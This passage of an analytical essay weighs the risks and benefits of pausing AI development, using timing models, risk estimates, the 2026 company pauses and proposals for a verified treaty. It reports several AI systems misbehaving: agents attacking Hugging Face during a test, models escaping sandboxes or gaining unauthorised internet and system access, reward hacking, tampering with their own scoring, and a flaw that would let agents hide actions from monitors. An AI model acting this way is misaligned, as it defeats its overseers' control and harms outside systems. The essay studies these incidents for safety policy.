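Bostrom's paper cites a minimal model of this trade-off by Binder (2021), *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Let h be the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from everything except superintelligence, and let p(t) be the probability that a superintelligence launched t years from now would cause one. The model assumes that a successful launch ends all further risk. The chance of a good outcome is then:

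e^(−ht) × [1 − p(t)]

The part before the multiplication sign is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the part after it is the chance that the launch goes well. Each extra year of waiting lowers the chance of surviving by a fraction h. It also raises the chance of a successful launch, by a fraction equal to the yearly fall in AI risk divided by 1 − p(t). The best date comes when the two fractions are equal:

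−p′(t) / [1 − p(t)] = h

Binder works with the probability that the AI is aligned, 1 − p(t). In those terms, we should wait as long as the yearly percentage growth in that probability is greater than the yearly background risk.

Now suppose AI risk starts at 20% and falls by about a tenth each year, so p(t) = 0.2e^(−0.1t). An immediate launch has an 80% chance of going well. The table shows how the best waiting time depends on the background risk.

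| Background risk per year | Best wait | AI risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome | Wait that does no better than launching now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 96% | 223 years |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% | 84% | 19 years |
| 2% | Just under 2 years | 17% | 80.3% | Just under 4 years |
| 2.5% or more | None | 20% | 80% | None |

With no background risk, nearly the same fall in AI risk made a wait of about 160 years best on the total view. A background risk of one in a thousand per year reduces that to 30 years.

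In this example, AI risk at the best launch date is h / (h + 0.1), which doesn't depend on the initial risk. If the background risk is 0.1%, someone who thinks a superintelligence launched today would be 90% likely to cause a catastrophe should also wait until the risk has fallen to 1%, which would take about 45 years instead of 30. So an optimist and a pessimist who agree about the background risk and the speed of safety progress should require the same level of safety before launch.

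Faster progress in making AI safer can shorten the best wait, because most of the reduction in risk comes early. With a background risk of 0.1% and AI risk starting at 20%, the best wait is about 79 years if AI risk falls by 1% of its current level each year, but only nine years if it falls by about 40%. If it falls by less than about 0.4%, waiting isn't worthwhile, because other dangers add more risk during the wait than AI safety progress removes.

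The rule can also mislead if people apply it one year at a time. Suppose safety research will achieve nothing for five years and then produce a discovery that cuts AI risk from 20% to 5%. In each of the first four years, the benefit of waiting another year seems to be zero. But with a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting for the discovery raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to about 94.5%.

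*The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) contained a similar mistake. It extended an economic model by Charles Jones so that society could pause AI to work on safety. According to a correction added in August 2025, the original code had looked for the best choice only among nearby options. With new code, pausing was best in some of the cases.

### Other dangers cost more than lost progress

At a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about 1%. The resources left unused in that time are worth only about 10^-8 of a billion-year future, or about a millionth of the loss from background risk. On the total view, then, the serious drawback of delay is that something else might destroy civilisation before AI can help protect it.

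Better protection against other dangers is valuable in itself, and it also makes it more acceptable to delay AI while people work to make it safe. If governments could cut the background risk from 1% to 0.1% a year by controlling dangerous biological research and reducing the chance of nuclear war, the best wait in the example would rise from eight years to 30, and the chance of a good outcome would rise from 84% to 96%.

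### How large the risks might be

Nobody can measure h directly, but there is some evidence about natural dangers. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural existential risk is below one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of natural catastrophes and how long other mammal species have typically survived. Existential risks from new technology have no comparable record, so estimates of them are judgements.

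McAleese's 2022 paper, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, relies mainly on the judgements that Ord published in 2020:

| Source of existential risk | Ord's estimate for a century |
|---|---|
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
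| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

McAleese treats the first five as state risks. Together they come to about 0.003% a year, which would be low enough for humanity to wait centuries. The next three he treats mainly as transition risks from technologies such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology, and they come to about 8% over the century. If we spread that 8% evenly over a hundred years and add the state risks, the background risk is about 0.09% a year, close to the lowest figure in the worked example. (Dividing Ord's total of one in six by a hundred would give a higher figure, but it would count AI twice.)

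Estimates of AI risk vary even more. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which experts on average gave an 18% chance that human-level AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and a later one in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared advanced AI with other kinds of cases and estimated a 5% to 60% chance that AI would take control of humanity's present resources. AI could do this without causing extinction, so these figures measure a different risk, and Freitas Groff says they required "a number of subjective judgment calls". All these estimates predate the AI systems of 2026.

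Ord's 10% also assumes that people will make serious efforts to reduce the risk. McAleese instead estimated the risk if somebody launched superintelligence immediately, and guessed 50% for a launch in 2022. He also guessed that each year of alignment research would cut the risk by about one percentage point, so that it would disappear after about 50 years.

He concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises other existential risks by less than about one percentage point. His figures support a higher limit. If a launch has only a 50% chance of success, half of the futures lost to a background catastrophe would have been lost to AI anyway. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% is a proportional gain of 2%, so the first year's delay is worthwhile if the background risk is below about 2%. The limit falls towards 1% as AI becomes safer. With an annual background risk of 0.09%,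 waiting the full 50 years would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to about 96%.

This result depends almost entirely on his two guesses. If each year of research cut AI risk by only 0.04 percentage points, the proportional gain would be 0.08% a year, and an immediate launch would be better at the same background risk. Estimates of h are also uncertain, but for moderate values of h, people will often disagree about delay because they disagree about how quickly AI will become safer.

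### When other technologies would arrive

Spreading the 8% evenly over a century hides the fact that a transition risk comes from the arrival of a particular technology. The added risk from delaying AI therefore depends on which technologies would arrive before it.

Suppose that superintelligence is ten years away, and that in fifteen years cheap laboratory equipment will let small groups make deadly new viruses, with a 3% chance of existential catastrophe soon afterwards. Delaying superintelligence by four years would add almost no biological risk, but a six-year delay would expose the world to the whole 3%, unless people could prevent the catastrophe without superintelligence.

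Building superintelligence early, so that it could help with the other dangerous technologies, would leave less time for alignment research. McAleese would prefer differential development, in which governments slow those technologies as well. That would allow a longer AI delay, but governments would have to control biotechnology and AI at the same time.

McAleese doesn't recommend waiting indefinitely. Alignment research will probably bring smaller gains as researchers solve the easier problems, and eventually another year of it will reduce AI risk by less than the existential risk other technologies add during that year.

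### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an economic model to argue that faster technological development often reduces existential risk in the long run, even when it increases it at first. Their *hazard rate* is the probability of catastrophe in each period, and in the simplest version it depends only on how advanced technology is. If society has to pass through a level of technology with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, spending ten years at that level lowers its chance of survival by about 1%, while spending five years there lowers it by about 0.5%.

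Stopping altogether is the worst choice in this version, because with any fixed hazard rate above zero, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if they repeated the century often enough, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

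The model also keeps Aschenbrenner's idea that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad doubted an earlier version of this argument, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their revised model withstands his criticism. In their main example, jumping ten years ahead raises humanity's long-run chance of survival from about 65% to 65.7%. That gain would disappear if the jump brought superintelligence before it was safe and so reduced the chance of a successful launch by just over 1%.

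The model has limited bearing on delaying AI because it describes a general acceleration, in which protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. A delay in AI would slow one technology and could let vaccine research continue. The result can also reverse if safety improves at a rate that doesn't depend on technological progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case in which the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the safety factor falls too slowly to offset the growth, and the chance is zero. People who want to delay AI usually assume something like this, because they expect alignment research to take a certain number of years.

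The growth argument also assumes sensible policy. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the paper, Shulman objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that this fear can persist however rich they become. An international agreement might then do more for safety than another decade of growth. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the earlier model, adds that little empirical evidence supports the model's equation linking wealth and safety spending to the hazard rate.

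### When speed itself is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat transition risk separately and find that it gives no general reason to prefer speed. Suppose the yearly danger from developing new technology is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power z. At half the speed, society takes twice as long to make the same discoveries. If z is 1, each year is half as dangerous and the total is unchanged. If z is 2, each year is a quarter as dangerous and the total falls by half. If z is 0.5, the total rises by about 41%.

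A value above 1 would make sense if people need time to learn from one dangerous experiment before they begin the next. For example, a company that released three new AI systems in a year might miss a warning sign in the first that would have led it to redesign the other two.

In the latest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, infers that pausing technology merely increases the time we are exposed to danger. But the safest rate can be above zero and still lower than today's, so slowing down could reduce risk. Suppose that development at today's speed brings a state risk of 0.1% a year and a transition risk of 0.4% a year, and that the yearly transition risk grows with the square of the speed. Total risk would then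 be lowest at half today's speed. If the two figures were swapped, it would be lowest at twice today's speed.

Even if a permanent halt would make disaster certain, we can infer very little from that about whether a five-year pause in training the largest AI models would be worthwhile. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their argument isn't a case against regulating risky technology, since they expect growth to bring strict regulation sooner and count this among its benefits.

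### What the models leave out

Binder's model has a single launch, after which humanity is either safe or doomed. Bostrom acknowledges that companies may introduce superintelligence through many gradual advances instead of in one launch, though he thinks the main considerations would still apply. Repeated launches could still make a difference. If ten successive generations of AI each carried a 1% risk, the total risk would be nearly 10%. A delay before the first generation would help with the other nine only if the lessons learned during the delay still applied to them.

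In the model, every AI catastrophe is also a complete loss. If an AI takeover would instead preserve half the value of a human-led future, the best wait at a background risk of 0.1% falls from 30 years to about 23, because AI risk matters half as much while a nuclear war that killed everyone would still be a complete loss.

Another simplification is that one decision-maker chooses the date for humanity. A government might believe that its enemies have a 1% chance of destroying it in each year without superintelligence, while the background risk to humanity is only 0.1% a year. If the government cared only about its own survival, it would launch after eight years, with an AI risk of 9%. Humanity would then have about a 90% chance of a good outcome, compared with 96% if the government had waited until year 30.

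Safety research might not help much in that situation. If researchers found a technique that immediately cut AI risk from 20% to 9%, this government would launch at once, and humanity's chance of a good outcome would rise only from about 90% to 91%. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the race to build human-level AI as a contest in which each country may act early to prevent a rival from acting first. The best launch date for humanity does not predict what such countries will do.

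Finally, the worked example assumes that AI risk falls with time, but it might fall mainly as researchers gain more capable systems to study. McAleese thinks that alignment research will probably become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, partly because researchers will have a better idea of how people will build it. If so, stopping AI development for ten years might bring much less than ten years of ordinary safety progress. Even with a background risk of only 0.1%, the first year of such a pause would have to cut a 20% AI risk by at least 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile.

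## What a delay in AI development could buy

The safety benefit of a pause depends on what people can do during it. Some work mainly needs calendar time. A parliament, for example, debates a bill at much the same speed however capable AI becomes. Other work needs access to advanced models, because researchers can't examine a dangerous behaviour until a system shows it. This difference affects both when a pause should start and how long it should last.

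### What people would do with the time

Alignment research needs both time and capable models to study. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or engage in significant deception. He writes that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if slowing down gave researchers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for more careful operations, more testing, and research on what happens inside AI models. Much of this work involves training a model, finding a fault and training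 again, which takes time even for a company with the best models.

Testing and security require both advance preparation and work with the model itself. Long before a model exists, engineers can limit how many people will have access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes work of this kind that began in April, when the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But nobody can be sure that a sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model, will contain a particular model until that model has tried to get out. Anthropic therefore asks outside testers to let the model attempt an escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before they begin an evaluation.

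Governments mainly need time to make laws and treaties. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Legislators can write rules on testing without a more advanced model, though inspectors would need access to the companies' models to enforce them.

An alarming incident can make governments act faster. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the end of September, the White House had agreed with China to set up an incident hotline and had issued an accord that, as Amodei notes, supports steps similar to his proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Binding laws would take longer than these measures did.

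Societies also need calendar time to decide what they want from AI. People have to see how a technology affects their work and families, argue about it, and vote. Elections are often years apart. Access to advanced models matters less for this, although people can't easily debate systems that only a few companies have used.

### Pausing early or late

A month of delay is worth about the same at any point before the dangerous system arrives if the work needs only calendar time, but it is worth more later if the work needs advanced models. If governments and companies will tolerate only a limited delay, this is a reason to save it for when the last models that are still safe to study are available.

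Suppose AI risk starts at 20% and the world is willing to pause for two years in total. If an early pause cuts the risk by 2% of its current level each year, the risk ends at about 19.2%. If a late pause cuts it by 20% of its current level each year, the risk ends at 12.8%. The late pause might never happen, because people might not recognise the moment or might refuse to stop. On these numbers, waiting for the late pause is still the better plan if the chance of it happening is more than about 11%.

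More capable models might also do some of the safety work. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI systems working as researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures. This is some evidence that safety research could speed up as AI improves, which would make a late pause more productive. It isn't evidence that the same fixes would hold in a superintelligence, or that AI speeds up safety research more than capabilities research. People would also have to trust the AI doing the work, and that trust becomes harder to justify as models get better at hiding their faults.

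The main reason to start early is that nobody knows where the danger begins. If capabilities double every four months, someone who misjudges the moment by six months will face systems almost three times as capable as they expected. Amodei thinks AI is already beginning to help build its successors, which could leave very little time between the last safe model and the first dangerous one. The July attack also happened during a test, so pausing just before release could be too late. Developers would have to stop before training the dangerous model, or at least before letting it use tools.

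Early action can also make a late pause more likely. In the example above, if a late pause has a 30% chance of happening, the expected AI risk is about 17.8%. If diplomats and engineers worked out in advance how to verify a pause, and this raised the chance to 60%, the expected risk would fall to about 15.7%. That reduction of more than two percentage points is larger than the 0.8-point reduction from research during the early pause.

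The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for this kind of preparation. Almost a quarter of those who had signed by 28 July did so anonymously. Preparing for a pause doesn't require pausing, but if AI advances quickly enough, there may not be time to finish preparing.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that companies should have "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they slow down voluntarily or are required to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She would not fix the length of the slowdown in advance. A company might, for example, resume training only after its latest model had stopped trying to escape from test environments. The length of the delay would then depend on test results, so the tests would need to detect the dangers that matter.

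### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted or postponed work on advanced models several times in 2026. Most of the interruptions involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for completing tasks. A training environment consists of the tasks and their scoring. Reinforcement learning follows pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

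| Company and date | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced in August | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, and longer for some |
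| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| Anthropic, announced in November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

The August pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Besides the Hugging Face attack, the company had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company using the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from each other, and to monitor more of its models' activity. The monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. It uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors,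 and continues to do so after the pause ends.

OpenAI also had to move its safety and alignment experiments to the more secure systems, and it gave those experiments priority. Safety researchers need to run advanced models too, so pausing all work on these models would also hold up safety research. A pause that stopped companies from training more capable models but let researchers keep studying existing ones securely would preserve more of the benefit of a delay.

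The new defences did not prevent another escape. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training again. During this pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web systems use. Advanced models are especially useful for this kind of safety work, though skill at finding flaws could also help a model escape.

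Anthropic's pauses dealt more with how models become misaligned. Its staff had been producing training environments faster than they could check them. Some encouraged *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. In February the company discarded three days of training after noticing signs of this in a model. During the April freeze it found problems, ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, in over 10% of the environments it was using, and it fixed those environments before allowing them back.

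To learn how flawed environments affect a model, Anthropic deliberately trained one on 80 of them. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and interfered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. This is good evidence that removing flawed environments prevents a dangerous kind of misalignment. But we can't infer from it how much the April freeze achieved, because Anthropic's normal training contains a much smaller share of flawed tasks. Human reviewers had also dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so some bad environments remained in use.

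Anthropic still had serious incidents. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations that it ran without the usual cyber safeguards. It later admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and called alignment "unsettled science". Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours, including one with a task that the model can't solve within the rules.

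### What became measurably safer

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the clearest numbers, comparing Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face attack, and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

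These differences are large, but they are between two models, and OpenAI did not test the same model before and after the pause. The company attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the two-week pause may have contributed little. Zero attempts also doesn't mean zero risk, since a hundred tests without an attempt would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

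Astra was also much more capable. In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. A model that misbehaves less often can still be more dangerous if each failure could do more damage. Good behaviour also may not carry over to the next model. At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

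Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

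Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm its latest delay either, because only the company knew the original date. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October. As the article acknowledges, a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the filing is evidence that the company did postpone something, though not that anything became safer as a result.

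### How far these measures are from an extra year

The measures that companies have adopted so far would provide much less than the year or two Amodei wants. Lifland models what would happen if developers had to wait before using each improved model for research on its successors. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these are medians with wide uncertainty, and he makes the generous assumption that the longer wait covers every small improvement from January 2027.

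A delay can still be useful if it moves people to safety work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, in the months before January, Anthropic is shifting more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects that include alignment. If 100 people did this for six weeks, they would contribute more than eleven person-years of work, even though Lifland estimates that postponing the run causes almost no delay in AI development. A company could move the same staff without postponing anything, but it would be more likely to fall behind its competitors.

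Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, not one or two, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that careful operation and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but thinks this won't be true of superintelligence. If he is right, the improvements of 2026 are weak evidence about how much a longer pause would achieve.

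### Estimates of how much risk a delay would remove

The available figures for how much existential risk a year of delay removes are personal judgements, not measurements. Researchers can compare how often a model misbehaves before and after a change in its training, but they can't observe what would have happened to civilisation if advanced AI had arrived a year later.

Barnett has said he would seriously consider supporting a pause if five years of delay cut existential risk by about ten percentage points, but not if it cut the risk by 0.001 points. He doubts that even a long, well-timed delay would have more than a tiny effect. Some people who replied to him thought a five-year delay would cut the risk by about ten points or more, and one thought a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve it.

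Halving a 20% risk would remove 10 percentage points and meet Barnett's condition, but halving a 5% risk would remove only 2.5. McAleese guesses that each year of research would reduce the risk by about one point, so five years would reduce it by about five, half of what Barnett mentions. People who agree that research would make AI much safer may therefore disagree about whether a five-year pause meets Barnett's condition, because they start from different estimates of the danger.

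They also disagree about how much a year of delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. The person who thought a pause could halve the risk would accept a year's delay for a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points, taking into account the chance of a war or pandemic in the meantime. In Barnett's example, the required reduction is two points a year. Both would probably support a five-year pause that removed ten points and would reject one that removed 0.001. If it removed one point, they would disagree about whether to support it because of their values, even if they agreed about its effects.

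## How a delay could shift AI to other developers and speed up racing

A five-year pause can reduce risk by ten percentage points only if nobody else builds superintelligence in the meantime. If one company or country stops while others carry on, advanced AI may arrive at about the same time, but from less careful developers.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Belrose (2023) made an early and detailed case that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe by sending AI research to less careful places, making later progress more abrupt, and leaving safety researchers with weaker models to study. Bostrom (2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. He writes from the standpoint of people alive now, but most of these dangers would also matter to a longtermist.

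### When a careful developer stops

Belrose assumes that a realistic pause would cover some Western countries and leave out others. She expects the least cautious researchers to join laboratories elsewhere, perhaps remotely. She also expects illegal laboratories in pausing countries to rent hardware abroad, and governments outside the pause to invest more in the hope of leaping ahead. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could push the work into the military. He thinks this could bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work.

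A pause that covered only the chips inside a country's borders would still let developers rent computing power abroad. Governments already face this problem. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power.

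Suppose that the leading developer would run a 10% risk of existential catastrophe if it carried on. Pausing would let it cut that to 6%, but there is a probability q that a rival overtakes it and launches with a 20% risk. The expected risk with the pause, in percentage points, is:

6 × (1 − q) + 20 × q = 6 + 14q

This is below 10 only if q is below about 29%. The limit depends heavily on how reckless the rival is.

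| Risk if the rival launches | The pause helps if the chance of the rival overtaking is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 44% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 9% |

The calculation assumes that the leader would certainly have stayed ahead without the pause. If the rival already had a 20% chance of finishing first, the expected risk without a pause would be 12%, and the pause would help as long as q stayed below 43%. Publishing safety research can also raise the limit on q. If the rival used the leader's findings to cut its own risk from 20% to 15%, the limit in the original example would rise from 29% to 44%.

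If a rival is as careful as the leading developer, the prospect of the rival taking the lead is no reason for the leader to keep going. But companies are poor judges of how careful their rivals are, since each has an interest in believing that its competitors are more dangerous. If three companies all believed this, each would have a reason to continue, even if it would be safer for all three to stop together.

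### Why a smaller lead is dangerous

A pause can increase risk even if no rival overtakes the developer that pauses. A developer with a six-month lead can spend up to six months testing its most dangerous system before a competitor catches up. If it pauses alone earlier, it has less time left for that testing.

Suppose a developer has a six-month lead and its risk starts at 10%. Each month of safety work now would cut the remaining risk by 1%, while each month of work on the finished system would cut it by 5%. If the developer saves all six months for the finished system, it launches with a risk of about 7.4%. If it pauses alone for four months now, it has two months left for the finished system and launches with a risk of about 8.7%. If its rivals also pause for those four months, it keeps its whole lead and launches with a risk of about 7.1%.

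Bostrom's more detailed models also favour saving any delay for late in development. He assumes that safety research advances fastest in the first weeks or months after developers have the complete system, because they can then test it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to complete the system sooner than developers otherwise would and then pause before deployment. This result depends on the assumed burst of progress. The plan also requires the developer to still have enough of a lead to pause.

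Belrose expects that as countries outside a pause caught up, governments inside it would face growing pressure to end it, and might end it all at once.

### Computing power and ideas that pile up

Most pause proposals that Belrose considered would stop companies from training larger models but leave chipmakers free to improve their chips. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that trend continued, AI systems could run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years. Companies could use all of that improvement at once when the pause ended. Belrose thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps of this kind, because researchers can't correct one system before a far more capable one arrives.

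Better algorithms could add much more to this overhang. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. The table combines the two trends.

| Length of pause | Gain from chips | Gain from chips and algorithms |
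|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.03 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 16 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 970 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | 940,000 times |

The bottom right figure is probably far too high, because researchers who couldn't run large experiments would find improvements more slowly, and companies that couldn't train larger models would have less reason to buy new chips. But controlling chips alone would still leave most of the problem unsolved for a pause of several years. The overhang is small for pauses of a few weeks, like those of 2026.

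A pause doesn't create this computing power, since chips and algorithms would have improved anyway. When the pause ended, AI would probably become no more capable than it would have been without one. People would have had extra years to prepare, but no experience with the systems in between. Governments could restore some of that experience by lifting the limit in steps. Doubling the permitted computing power every six months would release a 16-fold overhang over two years. Belrose doubts that politicians would keep to such a schedule, because she expects the end of a pause to become a partisan fight with little connection to the state of safety research.

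### Safety research with weaker models

Alignment researchers need to see how a system misbehaves, try a correction and check the result. Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, then the most capable model. She compared this to the years before 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study and relied on theory and toy experiments. In her view, that work achieved very little and may have misled people. She noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a leader in the theoretical work at the time, had admitted that its efforts failed.

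Later events support her point about timing, and Amodei now makes much the same point. If AI development had stopped in 2023 and not resumed, researchers would not have the AI agents whose escapes and reward hacking they are now learning to prevent.

Her optimism about alignment has held up less well. She found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being much more aligned than it was. She also thought gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network during training, would almost surely make a secret plan to kill people less likely. But gradient descent reinforces whatever earns a good score. Anthropic's experiment with flawed training tasks is evidence that training can create dangerous behaviour as well as remove it, though nothing as extreme as a secret plan to kill everyone.

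The objection that a pause would limit what researchers can learn is also weaker now than it was in 2023, because they could keep studying models much more capable than those available then.

### How closely rivals follow

The best public evidence on the size of the lead compares closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The research organisation Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap is wider in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

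These figures may understate the lead. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis a four-month gap would really be closer to eight. (The private results could exaggerate it, if testers ran the open models through outside companies that degraded their performance.)

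If the leader stopped, a rival four to eight months behind might need longer than that to overtake it, because followers can copy methods that have already worked but lose that advantage once they reach the frontier. Chinese developers also have less access to advanced chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own, though he was defending his government's export controls at the time. But the leader's closest rival may be another American company with a closed model, which this comparison leaves out.

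Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI and want to halt the development of superintelligence, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than that and longer than any of the measured gaps. A company could probably delay for a few weeks without losing its lead, but if the United States stopped alone for two years, q could easily pass 29%.

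### What a verified agreement would involve

If all the leading developers stopped together, none would fall behind. People have proposed treaties for this since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* adapted principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Bostrom warns that an agreement could leave its members in a prisoner's dilemma. Each country may prefer everyone stopping to everyone racing, but still do best if it secretly continues while the others stop. Verification makes cheating harder to hide and therefore less attractive.

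Scher and colleagues propose a much more detailed plan, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. Its members would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many, so companies couldn't train another model like it. People could keep using existing models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

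To enforce these limits, the coalition would find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones, and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would take about four years to perform 10^24. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after two years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about five months.

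For this reason the agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, which Scher and colleagues admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think inspectors could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Monitoring it would be much harder than counting chips, since a researcher can work on an algorithm without a data centre.

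The halt would last until certain conditions were met, which might include a record of several years of solving alignment problems, a consensus that researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and an internationally monitored project to build it. These conditions would keep the halt from ending on a fixed date while the danger remained. They would not slow a country outside the agreement, however, and Scher and colleagues expect that a US-Chinese agreement without enforcement elsewhere would last only a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

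They thought in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that it would not be enough once companies had trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI research. Governments would then have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to help build its successors, that point may be close.

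### What the United States and China have agreed

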